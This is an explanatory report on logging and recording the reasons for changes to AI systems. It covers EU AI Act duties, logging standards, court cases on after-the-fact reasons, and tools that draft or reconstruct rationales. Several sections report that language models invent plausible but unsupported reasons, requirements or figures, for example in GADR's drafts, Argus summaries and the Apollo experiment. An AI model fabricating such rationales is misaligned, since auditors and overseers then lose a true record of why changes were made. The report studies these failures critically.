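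The duty to give reasons is in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what a provider must put in a system's technical documentation. The list includes "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and decisions about trade-offs in meeting the Act's requirements. The bank would have to explain why its system considers income. If it had accepted slightly less accurate predictions to get results that staff could interpret, it would have to document that decision too.

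It is less clear whether the bank would have to record a reason for Keller's edit. Annex IV requires only a description of later changes, so a note of the old and new minimum income might be enough. But the bank also has to keep its documentation up to date, so if the minimum income is a key design choice, the documented rationale should fit the new figure. The bank initially decides which choices are key, and could easily treat this one as a routine setting.

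| | Logs (Article 12) | Technical documentation (Annex IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Automatically, while the system runs | By the provider, before release and after relevant changes |
| Reasons required | None | For key design choices and certain trade-offs |
| Kept by | The provider and the organisation using the system, for logs under their control | The provider |
| Kept for | At least six months, unless other law says otherwise | Ten years after release |

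If the bank refuses a loan in January and the applicant complains in September, the bank must still have a record of why the system was designed as it was, but it may already have deleted the log of what the system did with that application. Six months is only the minimum for keeping logs, and the Act requires a period that suits the system's purpose. Banks must also keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

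### Who gets to see the reasons for a model?

Companies that build general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the loan system, have a similar duty under Annex XI. The annex uses the same words as Annex IV about key design choices, rationale and assumptions, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* shows. Unlike a model card, this documentation does not have to be public. The provider makes it available on request to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities.

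A separate annex lists what the provider must give to companies that build on its model, and the rationale is not on that list. The bank might therefore have to explain its decision to use a model without being able to learn why the supplier trained it in a particular way. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of gap in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for recruitment systems, and found that companies using another firm's model may struggle to get the technical information they need to prove compliance, even though they are still legally responsible for the finished system.

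### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including the bank's loan system, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by Annex I.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has officially listed for the purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the date of that update, they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act.

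Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies the standard as EN 18286, which covers quality management. Under the Act, a quality management system must include procedures for modifying a high-risk system and a statement of who is responsible for what. These documents could help the bank check whether Keller was entitled to lower the minimum income.

### The two logging standards

Two further standards deal with logging itself. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out how to log events in AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

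The European standard was still a draft when the European Parliament updated its briefing, and Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards site, also lists it as under development. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. It is less clear whether the international standard has been published. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, calls it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the European edition as a final draft. The year in the name suggests publication in 2026 but doesn't prove that it has happened.

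The draft that went to a vote in November 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a good idea of what a standard log entry may look like. It lists five typical components, which for Keller's edit might be:

```
time      2026-03-03T23:41:08Z
source    loan-assistant/config
event     configuration change
data      minimum_income_eur: 2000 -> 1500
severity  low
```

This entry has all five components but doesn't include the reason for the change. Keller could have put the reason in an annotation, a note that a person or program may add to explain an event. The draft mentions annotations but does not list them among the components of an ordinary entry.

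The draft does require reasons for how an organisation sets up its logging. The technical documentation must "explain and justify" which events count as relevant, which of those the system logs, how precise the timestamps are, and what limits storage and privacy impose. The bank would therefore have to justify its decision to log changes to the minimum income, but not the changes themselves. This duty is still useful, because if the bank had decided not to log such changes, an auditor could read why and challenge the decision.

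VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the same draft by the German electrotechnical association, lists the details that a log must include, such as error codes, failed operations, repeated attempts and recovery steps. These are mainly useful to an engineer looking for a fault. But VDE also interprets the draft to mean that log entries should link to the system's design decisions. An auditor could then trace a refused loan to the documented reason for the minimum income requirement.

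The European draft focuses more on whether a system operated as it should have. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to check that the system matched the version its provider released and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without recording why anything happened.

Two details of the draft would help the bank, though. The draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. If the higher refund limit was supposed to end on 17 March but stayed at 500 euros, that could be worth logging, provided that someone had set up the software to expect a change. Where harm is irreversible, the draft also requires logs to be kept longer, until someone can identify the harm and trace it to its cause. If an AI system misses a tumour on a scan and a doctor discovers it two years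 later, keeping logs for six months would not be enough.

### Rules that require a reason for a change

The Australian government's AI technical standard comes closest to requiring a record of what the bank wanted to know in April. Its *Statement 4* requires government agencies to make their AI systems auditable from end to end, which "may include" recording who modified the system, under what authority and for what reason. An agency that recorded all three would have good evidence of whether a change was legitimate. But the standard makes only auditability compulsory and offers this record as one way to achieve it, so an agency could leave out the reason.

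Some binding rules do demand reasons, as these examples from drug manufacturing and from state laws on the most advanced AI models show:

| Rule | Type of change | Is a reason required? |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) | Changes to an electronic record | No |
| US rules on drug manufacturing (21 CFR 211.194) | Changes to an established test method | Yes, with supporting data |
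| EU guide to good manufacturing practice, Annex 11 (2011 version) | Changes to relevant data, and deletions | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Material changes to a published safety framework | Yes, within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Revisions to a safety protocol | No, only records and dates |

Drug inspectors need to know why a test result was changed, and they need some way to check the reason. Suppose a batch of tablets fails a purity test, and a technician deletes the result and runs the test again. This may be proper if the instrument was faulty, but if the technician just wanted a better number, patients could receive bad tablets. The old value, the new value and the time would be the same in both cases, so an inspector couldn't use them to tell which had happened.

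The US rules on electronic records require a time-stamped audit trail in which changes may not hide earlier entries. They do not require a reason for each change, but a signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The bank could copy this signature rule with almost no effort. Its entry for the refund limit would then show whether Brandt had approved the new limit or only reviewed the edit to the file.

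The rule for test methods is a better model for important changes. A laboratory that modifies an established method must record its reason, along with data showing that the new method is at least as accurate and reliable as the old one. This requirement is much harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, because an inspector can examine the data.

California's law applies to developers that make very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change. If it redacts something, for example to protect a trade secret, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

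These duties apply to the framework, not the model. A developer that raised the level of risk at which it delays a release would have to say why. The same provision would not require it to explain publicly why it rewrote its chatbot's system prompt, even if the new prompt affected millions of conversations the next day.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 put more emphasis on keeping evidence. It required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as they deployed the model and five years afterwards. They also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. These records would have let an outsider check whether a test supported a release, but not find out why the developer had revised its protocol. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 with an agreement to amend it to bring it closer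 to California's law.

### Asking for the reason afterwards

If the records don't give a reason, a regulator can ask for one. The Digital Omnibus, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), lets the AI Office order companies to explain their AI systems and to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary. During an inspection, its officials can question staff and record the answers. The Office can also have a company fined for giving incorrect or misleading information. These powers mainly cover systems from companies that also make the underlying model.

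An order to retain documents is most useful early, because it cannot recover logs the company has already deleted. An engineer asked to explain a change a year later may give a post hoc rationale in good faith, and the threat of a fine does little to prevent that.

US administrative law limits which reasons an agency can use to defend a decision in court. The leading case, SEC v. Chenery, began when the managers of a utility company bought shares in it during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them profit because, it said, earlier court decisions about managers' duties forbade it. When the managers challenged the order, the SEC also defended it by pointing to its own experience with such reorganisations. In 1943, the Supreme Court held that it could judge the order only on the ground the SEC had originally given, and that this ground was wrong.

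The SEC then reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time based on its own experience. The Court upheld that decision in 1947. The rule therefore allows an agency to find a better reason later, but not to claim that it had that reason all along.

The Court applied the same distinction in 2020, in Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California. The department had decided to end DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Nine months later, a new secretary offered further reasons. The Court refused to consider them because, without making a new decision, the department could only explain its original reasons more fully. The bank could adopt this principle too. In April, the head of payments could decide to keep the limit of 500 euros and give reasons, but those reasons would not explain what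 Keller did in March.

### A complete record with a false reason

Under Chenery, an agency has to stand by its recorded reason, but that reason may not be the real one. This was the problem in Department of Commerce v. New York. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He wrote in a memo that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In the memo, he also compared several ways to get the data and considered whether the question would discourage people from responding.

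This was excellent documentation by the standards of most commits and decision records. It included a goal, a need, alternatives, evidence and side effects. The Supreme Court agreed that the evidence could reasonably support the decision.

During the lawsuit, however, the government added more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. These showed that Ross had been interested in a citizenship question since shortly after taking office in early 2017, long before the Justice Department's request. His staff had tried without success to get the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts to ask for the data. The Justice Department sent its request only after Ross had spoken to the attorney general. It then declined to meet census officials to discuss whether other data would serve its purpose just as well.

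In June 2019, the Court ruled five to four that the stated reason seemed contrived, and sent the matter back to the Commerce Department. The government dropped the question the next month.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of almost any decision could now search for signs of a hidden motive. The majority accepted that officials often have several motives, and that an unstated one is not enough to invalidate a decision. It considered this case unusual because the agency's explanation differed so much from what the evidence showed.

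An auditor of an AI system should draw a similar distinction. If Keller wanted both to shorten waiting times and to impress a manager, the first reason could still be genuine. It would be different if Keller had decided on 500 euros in January and then asked three departments to come up with a need for it. The finished ADR could look the same in both cases, so the auditor would have to compare it with messages and drafts from before the decision.

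These court rulings bind federal agencies, not private companies. A bank or an AI developer can usually change its explanation without losing a case for that reason alone. Its auditors can still follow the courts in treating a reason recorded at the time and one offered later as different kinds of evidence.

### Do these duties produce boilerplate?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database whenever they remove or restrict a user's content. A common objection to such rules is that people who must give a reason will write whatever meets the requirement. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million entries from eight social media companies in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. Nobody can write that many reasons individually, so software has to fill in standard categories and phrases. The researchers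 also found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent.

Standard reasons can be a problem even where the numbers are smaller. American lenders that turn down an applicant must give the specific main reasons, and the government's sample form includes a checklist of reasons, one of which is insufficient income. Ticking that box is quick and may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how far the applicant's income fell below the minimum or who set that minimum.

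The objection is a good argument against requiring a written reason for every event. If the bank's staff had to explain each of a hundred small edits a week, they would soon start repeating a stock phrase, and a reader would struggle to find the few explanations that someone had thought about. The AI Act sensibly requires reasons for key design choices but not for each logged event. But a later change can matter as much as the original design, and Annex IV requires only a description of the change.

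Even a boilerplate reason can be useful evidence. If a technician enters "typing error" for 40 changes in one night, an inspector can ask why there were so many. Giving a false reason is also riskier than leaving the field blank, because an email or test result may later contradict it.

The bank could require a reason only for changes to spending limits, access to customer data and rules about who qualifies for a loan. It could also require a test result or a dated request with each reason, as the drug laboratories do. Anyone who gave "more claims than staff can handle" as a reason would then have to include a count of the waiting claims, which Brandt could have checked before approving the change.

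## Why are reasons left out, and what has been tried to keep them?

Most software designers think reasons are worth recording, but they often leave them out because the work of recording them benefits somebody else. Some reasons are also hard to put into words, some could hurt an organisation in court, and AI agents now make decisions faster than people can write them down. Newer tools make recording easier, require it, or try to reconstruct the reasons later. They can save a lot of useful information, but a reader usually can't tell from their output alone whether a stated reason was the real one.

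### The writer does the work

*A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) covered 81 software designers with an average of 17 years in the industry. About 85% considered reasons important for justifying a design, and 89% said they frequently reasoned about their choices. Indifference therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of missing reasons. However, the researchers recruited through their own contacts, and designers who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

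About 90% of the designers rated the benefits of a design as important, but only 62% said the same of its weaknesses. An auditor checking whether the bank understood the risk of a higher refund limit would mostly need a record of the weaknesses.

*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tang's research identified obstacles to recording reasons, including a lack of time or budget, the lack of a suitable tool, and designers who were not aware of the need. In an industrial case study, *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges* (2016), the architects saw the value of recording their reasons, and some had trouble recovering the reasons for older designs. But they would not accept a more time-consuming process, because most of their projects were already short of time.

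Dhar and colleagues point out that architects also have to document a decision while they are still concentrating on the design, and that they may not know which details to record. A template helps them choose the details, but they still have to record them while designing. *Software Architecture in Practice* (2023) found that most organisations studied had standard templates, which commonly included a section for reasons, but that their tools did little to ensure that anyone completed the documents.

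Recorded reasons help later readers. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) describes an experiment in which people had to make design decisions after the requirements had changed. Both individuals and teams decided more effectively with a record of the original goals and alternatives than without one.

But the person who writes such a record may never use it. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, Henshaw and Ji, 2026) notes that earlier schemes for tracing requirements failed because they took too much effort from people who didn't benefit. At the bank, Keller would have needed perhaps ten minutes to explain the new limit, shortly before midnight on 3 March. The explanation might have saved two departments days of argument in April, but it would not have helped Keller finish the change.

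### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that documents could never contain everything a programmer knows about a program. His essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a team that had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A second team, which wanted to extend the compiler, had the code, full documentation and advice from the first team, but often proposed clumsy additions that made no use of what the compiler could already do. The first team saw the problem immediately and found simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

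Naur said the first team had a "theory" of the program, meaning that they could explain how it related to the world, why each part was the way it was, and how to fit in something new. He believed nobody could rebuild such a theory from documents alone, because it includes an ability people can't reduce to rules, that of seeing that a new problem resembles an old one.

Naur relied on a few cases from experience, and the experiment with changed requirements suggests that even a partial record is useful. An auditor also rarely needs the whole theory. A note such as "Until 17 March, because of the card outage" is easy to write and would have answered much of the bank's question. Keller would find it harder to explain why the prompt uses "you may refund" instead of "you should refund" if that choice came from months of watching how the model responds to different wordings. The bank can preserve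 some of this knowledge by having a second person work on the prompt with Keller before Keller leaves.

### Written reasons can be used in court

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a frank explanation may end up in front of a judge, and some companies write less as a result. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and he criticised how far the company had gone to avoid a paper trail. Google had trained employees to avoid words that might suggest market power, and its system deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default.

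That case was mainly about everyday messages, so it doesn't show how often engineers leave reasons out of design records for fear of lawyers. But good design records can be especially damaging in a lawsuit because they list risks and rejected options. The bank's decision record might state that the bank considered raising the limit only for outage claims but rejected this because the assistant could not reliably recognise them. An opposing lawyer could present this as proof that the bank knew about the weakness and raised the limit for everybody anyway.

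The same entry could help the bank by showing that it considered the risk and ran a trial. The bank should have its lawyers set fixed periods for keeping design records, and tell staff that they may record doubts. It must not start deleting records once it expects a dispute.

### Decisions that nobody noticed

Coding agents also create a problem of volume. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers. *Lore* argues that agents are speeding up the loss of reasons, but it does not measure the loss.

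*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives a better idea of the scale. It covers 180 short programming tasks whose instructions leave gaps for a model to fill, such as a request for a login system that doesn't specify how to store passwords. The reference list for these tasks contains 676 unstated assumptions, or 3.8 per task, in programs that average about 11 lines.

At that rate, 1,000 lines of code would contain about 350 assumptions, and spending one minute on each would take a person almost six hours. Many of the assumptions are trivial, and larger programs probably have fewer per line because later code repeats earlier choices. But even with plenty of time, people can't write down the reason for a choice they don't know the agent has made.

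These causes call for different remedies:

| Cause | Possible remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The writer does the work for somebody else | Software drafts the record, or a gate blocks changes without one | People may approve poor drafts or enter empty phrases |
| Some knowledge is hard to write down | Staff work together, and the bank keeps the original discussions | Knowledge leaves with the staff |
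| Lawyers may use the record | Clear rules on what to keep and for how long | A fuller record still carries more legal risk |
| Agents make too many decisions | The software lists the agent's assumptions | Its explanation of them may be invented |

### Reasons inside the commit

*Lore*, by the independent researcher Ivan Stetsenko, proposes putting the reasons in the commit message. The first line gives the purpose of the change, and labelled lines at the end, known in Git as trailers, contain the details. Keller's message might have been:

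```
Clear the backlog of refund claims from the card outage

Constraint: Payments above 500 euros need a second signature
Rejected: Higher limit for outage claims only | assistant cannot
  reliably tell which claims those are
Rejected: Temporary staff | training takes a month
Confidence: medium
Reversibility: clean
Directive: Lower the limit to 100 euros on 17 March 2026
Tested: 200 old claims, 196 decided correctly
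Not-tested: Several claims from one customer on the same day
```

Labelling the reasons in a commit message takes little more effort than writing a good ordinary message, and a program can search the labels. The reasons also stay attached to the exact change they explain, unlike those in an architecture decision record kept in a separate file. They can still disappear from the main history if somebody squashes several commits into one.

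The "Directive" line is an instruction for whoever edits the file next. It would not lower the limit by itself, and an agent that had read it could lose it during context compaction unless the agent's software pinned the line. The format has no label for who authorised the change. All the labels are optional, so "Update refund limit" would still be an acceptable message.

Stetsenko expects agents to write most of these entries and people to review them, since the agents already have the relevant information when they commit. He concedes that people may approve poor entries without much thought. The paper contains only a plan for a test, in which two teams would work on the same project for six months, one with the format and one without. The planned measures include how often agents complete their tasks and how often they propose an approach that the team has already rejected. These measures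 would show whether the entries help the next developer, but not whether the reasons in them are true.

The paper also describes git-ai, a project that keeps the full conversation between a developer and an agent and links it to the resulting lines of code. Stetsenko prefers short entries because future agents can read only a limited amount of text. For an audit, though, the conversation is better evidence. If Keller had typed only "raise the limit to 500", the conversation would show that any reason in the commit message, such as shorter waiting times, came from the agent.

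### Decision records from meetings

Teams often settle a design by talking about it, so a program that drafts the record from a recording could save them most of the writing. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) built a system of AI agents that works from meeting transcripts. It lists possible decisions, checks the list for overlaps and omissions, and revises it. It then looks up background information, including other projects' decision records, and writes a draft in Nygard's format.

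The system was tested on five meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. Four experienced architects identified 23 decisions in the transcripts, and the system's 17 drafts covered about 18 of them. Team members also rated the drafts and agreed with the stated decision in 52 of 55 ratings.

Some of the errors would matter a great deal in an audit. One participant pointed out that the team had discussed using a Python script but had not definitely decided on it. The draft for an online game stated that the game should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users, which nobody had said in the meeting. These figures, precise enough to make an invented requirement look well researched, came from an unrelated project's decision record that the drafting system had found while looking for background.

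da Silva and Gama therefore treat the output as a draft for people to correct. The bank could go further by leaving out the background search and linking each statement to the moment in the recording when somebody made it. The test did not include commercial teams, and it did not check whether an outsider could understand the decisions from the drafts. The method also needs a meeting. If Keller raised the limit alone late at night, there would be nothing to transcribe.

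### Assumptions in generated code

AssumptionMiner, the tool in Wu's paper, lists the choices a model made that the instructions had left open. In the login example, the model stored passwords using MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The code would pass an ordinary test because users could log in. A shortened record of this assumption might be:

```
category      security
description   the code stores passwords as MD5 hashes
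rationale     MD5 is simple and built into Python
alternatives  bcrypt, SHA-256
severity      high
```

A developer can change the description or pick an alternative, and the tool then rewrites only the affected part of the code.

To judge such a tool, researchers usually compare its output with a reference list and calculate two figures:

```
precision = correct items the tool reported / all items it reported
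recall    = correct items the tool reported / all items on the list
```

Suppose the list has 10 assumptions and the tool reports 12, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%. Low precision means a reader has to sort through false reports, and low recall means the tool misses assumptions.

The best combination of open models in the study reached 81% precision and 82% recall under a lenient rule that required only the right category. Under that rule, a tool that reported a missing limit on login attempts could get credit for finding the MD5 problem, because both concern security. When Wu used a stricter rule that required the tool to identify the same decision, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.82 to 0.66.

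Another AI model, GPT-4o, drafted the reference list, and people checked the assumptions for only 30 of the 180 tasks. Just five of the 676 assumptions concerned security. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool finds the most dangerous assumptions.

The "rationale" field needs particular caution because its explanations are post hoc. Wu describes the tool as producing the code and the assumptions together, but in the published algorithm, a model looks for assumptions in finished code. The scores cover only the category and the description, not the rationale. A developer can confirm by reading the code that it uses MD5, but not that the model chose MD5 because it was simple.

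### Blocking a change without a reason

If people won't record reasons voluntarily, software can refuse their changes until they do. Gower and colleagues have designed such a gate for computer models of engineering projects, such as rockets. It would apply eight rules, which include the following:

- Every important number must refer to its source or carry the marker "unresolved".
- Every value must have a status from a fixed list, so that readers can tell a guess from a verified result.
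- Anyone who lowers a value's status, for instance from "verified" to "assumption", must give their name, the date and a reason.
- A safety-critical value must have a working link to the evidence for it.
- A change from an AI system must carry a signature and wait until a reviewer other than the system that proposed it has accepted it.

The "unresolved" marker is a particularly good idea because it gives people an honest way to fill in a required field when they don't know the answer. Otherwise, they will often make something up. If Keller had entered "500 euros, reason unresolved", Brandt would have known what to ask. People might overuse the marker, so Gower and colleagues plan to track how often it appears.

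The gate's designers have not built it yet, and they acknowledge that it could not detect a careless review, a coordinated lie or a working link to the wrong document. For example, it would block a change to a safety-critical value that had no link to evidence, but it would allow the change if the link led to last year's trial. They also suggest that AI systems fill in the fields for their own changes, which would save people the work but could fill the record with reasons that nobody had held.

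### A record that answered six questions

Another approach is to have the software record its options whenever it makes a decision. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a prototype that receives a goal and several ways of reaching it, removes those that break a rule, and chooses among the rest. The prototype saves a "decision artifact" with the options, the result of the rule check for each, and the choice.

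Chernov compared these records with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change at a time. The test used rules and sample cases from a public library for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. Chernov then asked which of six questions a reader could answer from each record alone:

| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
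|---|---|---|
| Did the system accept the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an option that complied with the rules? | Yes | No |
| Can a reader derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

The six-to-two score is limited evidence because Chernov chose the questions, and an admission controller never receives more than one proposal, so its log could not have included any others. The comparison shows that software can keep a more useful record when it evaluates several options, but no auditors took part, so it doesn't show that such a record leads them to better conclusions.

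The last question sounds the most demanding, and the prototype passed it in all ten decisions. But Chernov derived each decision again by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the rule check and confirming that the system had chosen it. This method would have repeated any mistake in the rule check.

The recorded reason also contains very little information. In Chernov's printed example, it consists of the chosen option's name and "score: 2.00". For the disputed refund, a similar record might show that the assistant could have paid the claim or passed it to staff, and that paying scored higher. The bank would then have to find out who designed the score and why. Chernov did not test the ranking of options, the use of information about the current situation, or the speed of decisions under load.

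Real rules can also be hard to fit into a form. The first version of the prototype could express only three of the library's 49 policies, because its rules could only compare single values and most of the policies applied to every item in a group. Chernov extended it to cover 28. An organisation should test compulsory fields on a few dozen of its own past decisions before letting them block anyone's work.

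### Finding reasons that somebody wrote down

For older changes, the only option is to reconstruct the reasons. Sun and colleagues built a tool for this, Argus, after their study of 63 commits. It searches the commit message, issue reports, reviews and code comments for sentences about the goal, the need and the alternatives. A language model then summarises those sentences. The researchers used 13 of the commits to develop the tool and the other 50 to test it.

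| Type of sentence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Need | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Alternatives | 15.4% | 80.0% |
| All three | 51.4% | 93.2% |

Argus found nearly everything the annotators had found, but almost half of the sentences it picked were wrong. The researchers deliberately favoured recall because a reader can ignore an irrelevant sentence, but the summary can't include one that the search missed.

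That trade-off is reasonable for goals but much riskier for needs and alternatives, where most of the sentences were wrong. Some of these errors carried over into the summaries. Of the 33 summaries of needs that the researchers assessed, nine were for commits in which the annotators had found no need. Of the 14 summaries of alternatives, nine were for commits in which they had found no alternative. An auditor could read such a summary and believe that the developers had weighed an option they had never considered.

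Newer models did not solve this. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 had an overall precision of 42.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 29.4%. Instructions written specifically for GPT-5.2 raised its precision to 52.4%, about the same as the older, smaller model that Argus normally uses. The researchers suspect that stronger models read too much into background information.

Twelve Java programmers then tried the summaries on 18 unfamiliar commits. They rated the summaries helpful in 29 of 35 ratings, and thought they would save effort in 30. The researchers did not measure whether the programmers worked faster or understood the changes correctly. The programmers saw the commit message, the edit and the summary, but not the discussions behind the summary, so they could not easily have noticed if a stated need was invented. Three of them asked for links to the sources, which Argus already stores and could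 display.

### Reasons from general knowledge

Argus at least starts from sentences that somebody wrote about the project. Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models could supply the reasons for a design without such sentences. They collected 100 software design problems from GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow, each with its solution and the arguments people had given for that solution. They then gave five language models the problems and solutions and asked for the arguments. In one of three versions of the test, the models also received background information from a web search, but not the original discussions.

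Across the three versions, precision was 0.27 to 0.28 and recall was 0.63 to 0.72. For example, if a person gave three arguments and the model gave seven, with two in common, precision would be 2/7, or 0.29, and recall would be 2/3, or 0.67.

The researchers judged 64% to 69% of the other arguments helpful and only about 2% to 3% potentially misleading, so the low precision doesn't mean these arguments were bad. The people in the study usually gave fewer than three arguments and may have had others in mind. The study also used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a current model would probably write better arguments. But a better argument for a decision isn't necessarily the one that persuaded the people who made it. If the model's input doesn't show what persuaded them, a stronger model can only make a better guess.

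### A plausible reason that nobody had

Gower and colleagues give an example from a public computer model of the Apollo 11 mission. The model records that the rocket's first stage had five engines to provide the necessary thrust, but not why it had five rather than four or six. Its numbers also conflict, since five engines with a thrust of 6,770 kilonewtons each give 33.85 meganewtons, less than the 34.5 required in the model.

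The researchers put 15 questions about such reasoning to three commercial language models. When they added deadline pressure, nine of the 15 answers included claims that the Apollo model could not support. All the invented claims were historically plausible, and the most capable language model invented them most fluently. The researchers then added notes by hand on where each value came from and how certain it was, and instructed the language models to respect them. Only one of 45 answers was then unsupported. So a language model is less likely to invent a reason if the record shows clearly where its information ends.

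A reconstruction can still be useful if it has a clear label. Suppose that in May, a developer at the bank wants to lower the refund limit and finds this note:

```
RECONSTRUCTED on 20 April 2026 by a language model
reason   probably to clear the backlog of claims after the card outage
sources  commit 7c41e0a; staff chat of 2 March about the backlog
unknown  who asked for the change, and whether it was temporary
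```

The developer can check whether there is still a backlog. If not, the bank may be able to lower the limit, whether or not Keller was thinking of the backlog in March. For maintenance, a suggested reason mainly has to help people understand the current system. If the guess is wrong, a developer who checks it before relying on it will often lose only a little time.

The note can't be used the same way in a dispute about responsibility. Whether Keller acted for a permitted purpose depends on what Keller wanted, not on the best reason anyone can find for the change. The staff chat about the backlog is consistent both with the head of payments ordering the higher limit and with Keller raising it unasked, and a model that has to give a reason will probably give the more respectable one.

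A false reason can also hide a failure. If the field is empty, the bank knows that nobody explained the change and that Brandt approved it anyway. Once a model has filled the field, the procedure appears to have worked. An entry like "OK" or "business need" in a compulsory field has a similar effect if the bank only counts completed fields. The bank should pick a few entries at random each month, ask the people who wrote them about them, and look for a message or test result from before the change.

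Investigators can use a reconstruction as a guide to the sources, as long as they draw their conclusions from the sources themselves. The bank should therefore store reconstructions separately, because one copied into the original reason field could lose its label. It should also ask Keller why the limit went up before sharing the model's version, which might influence what Keller remembers.
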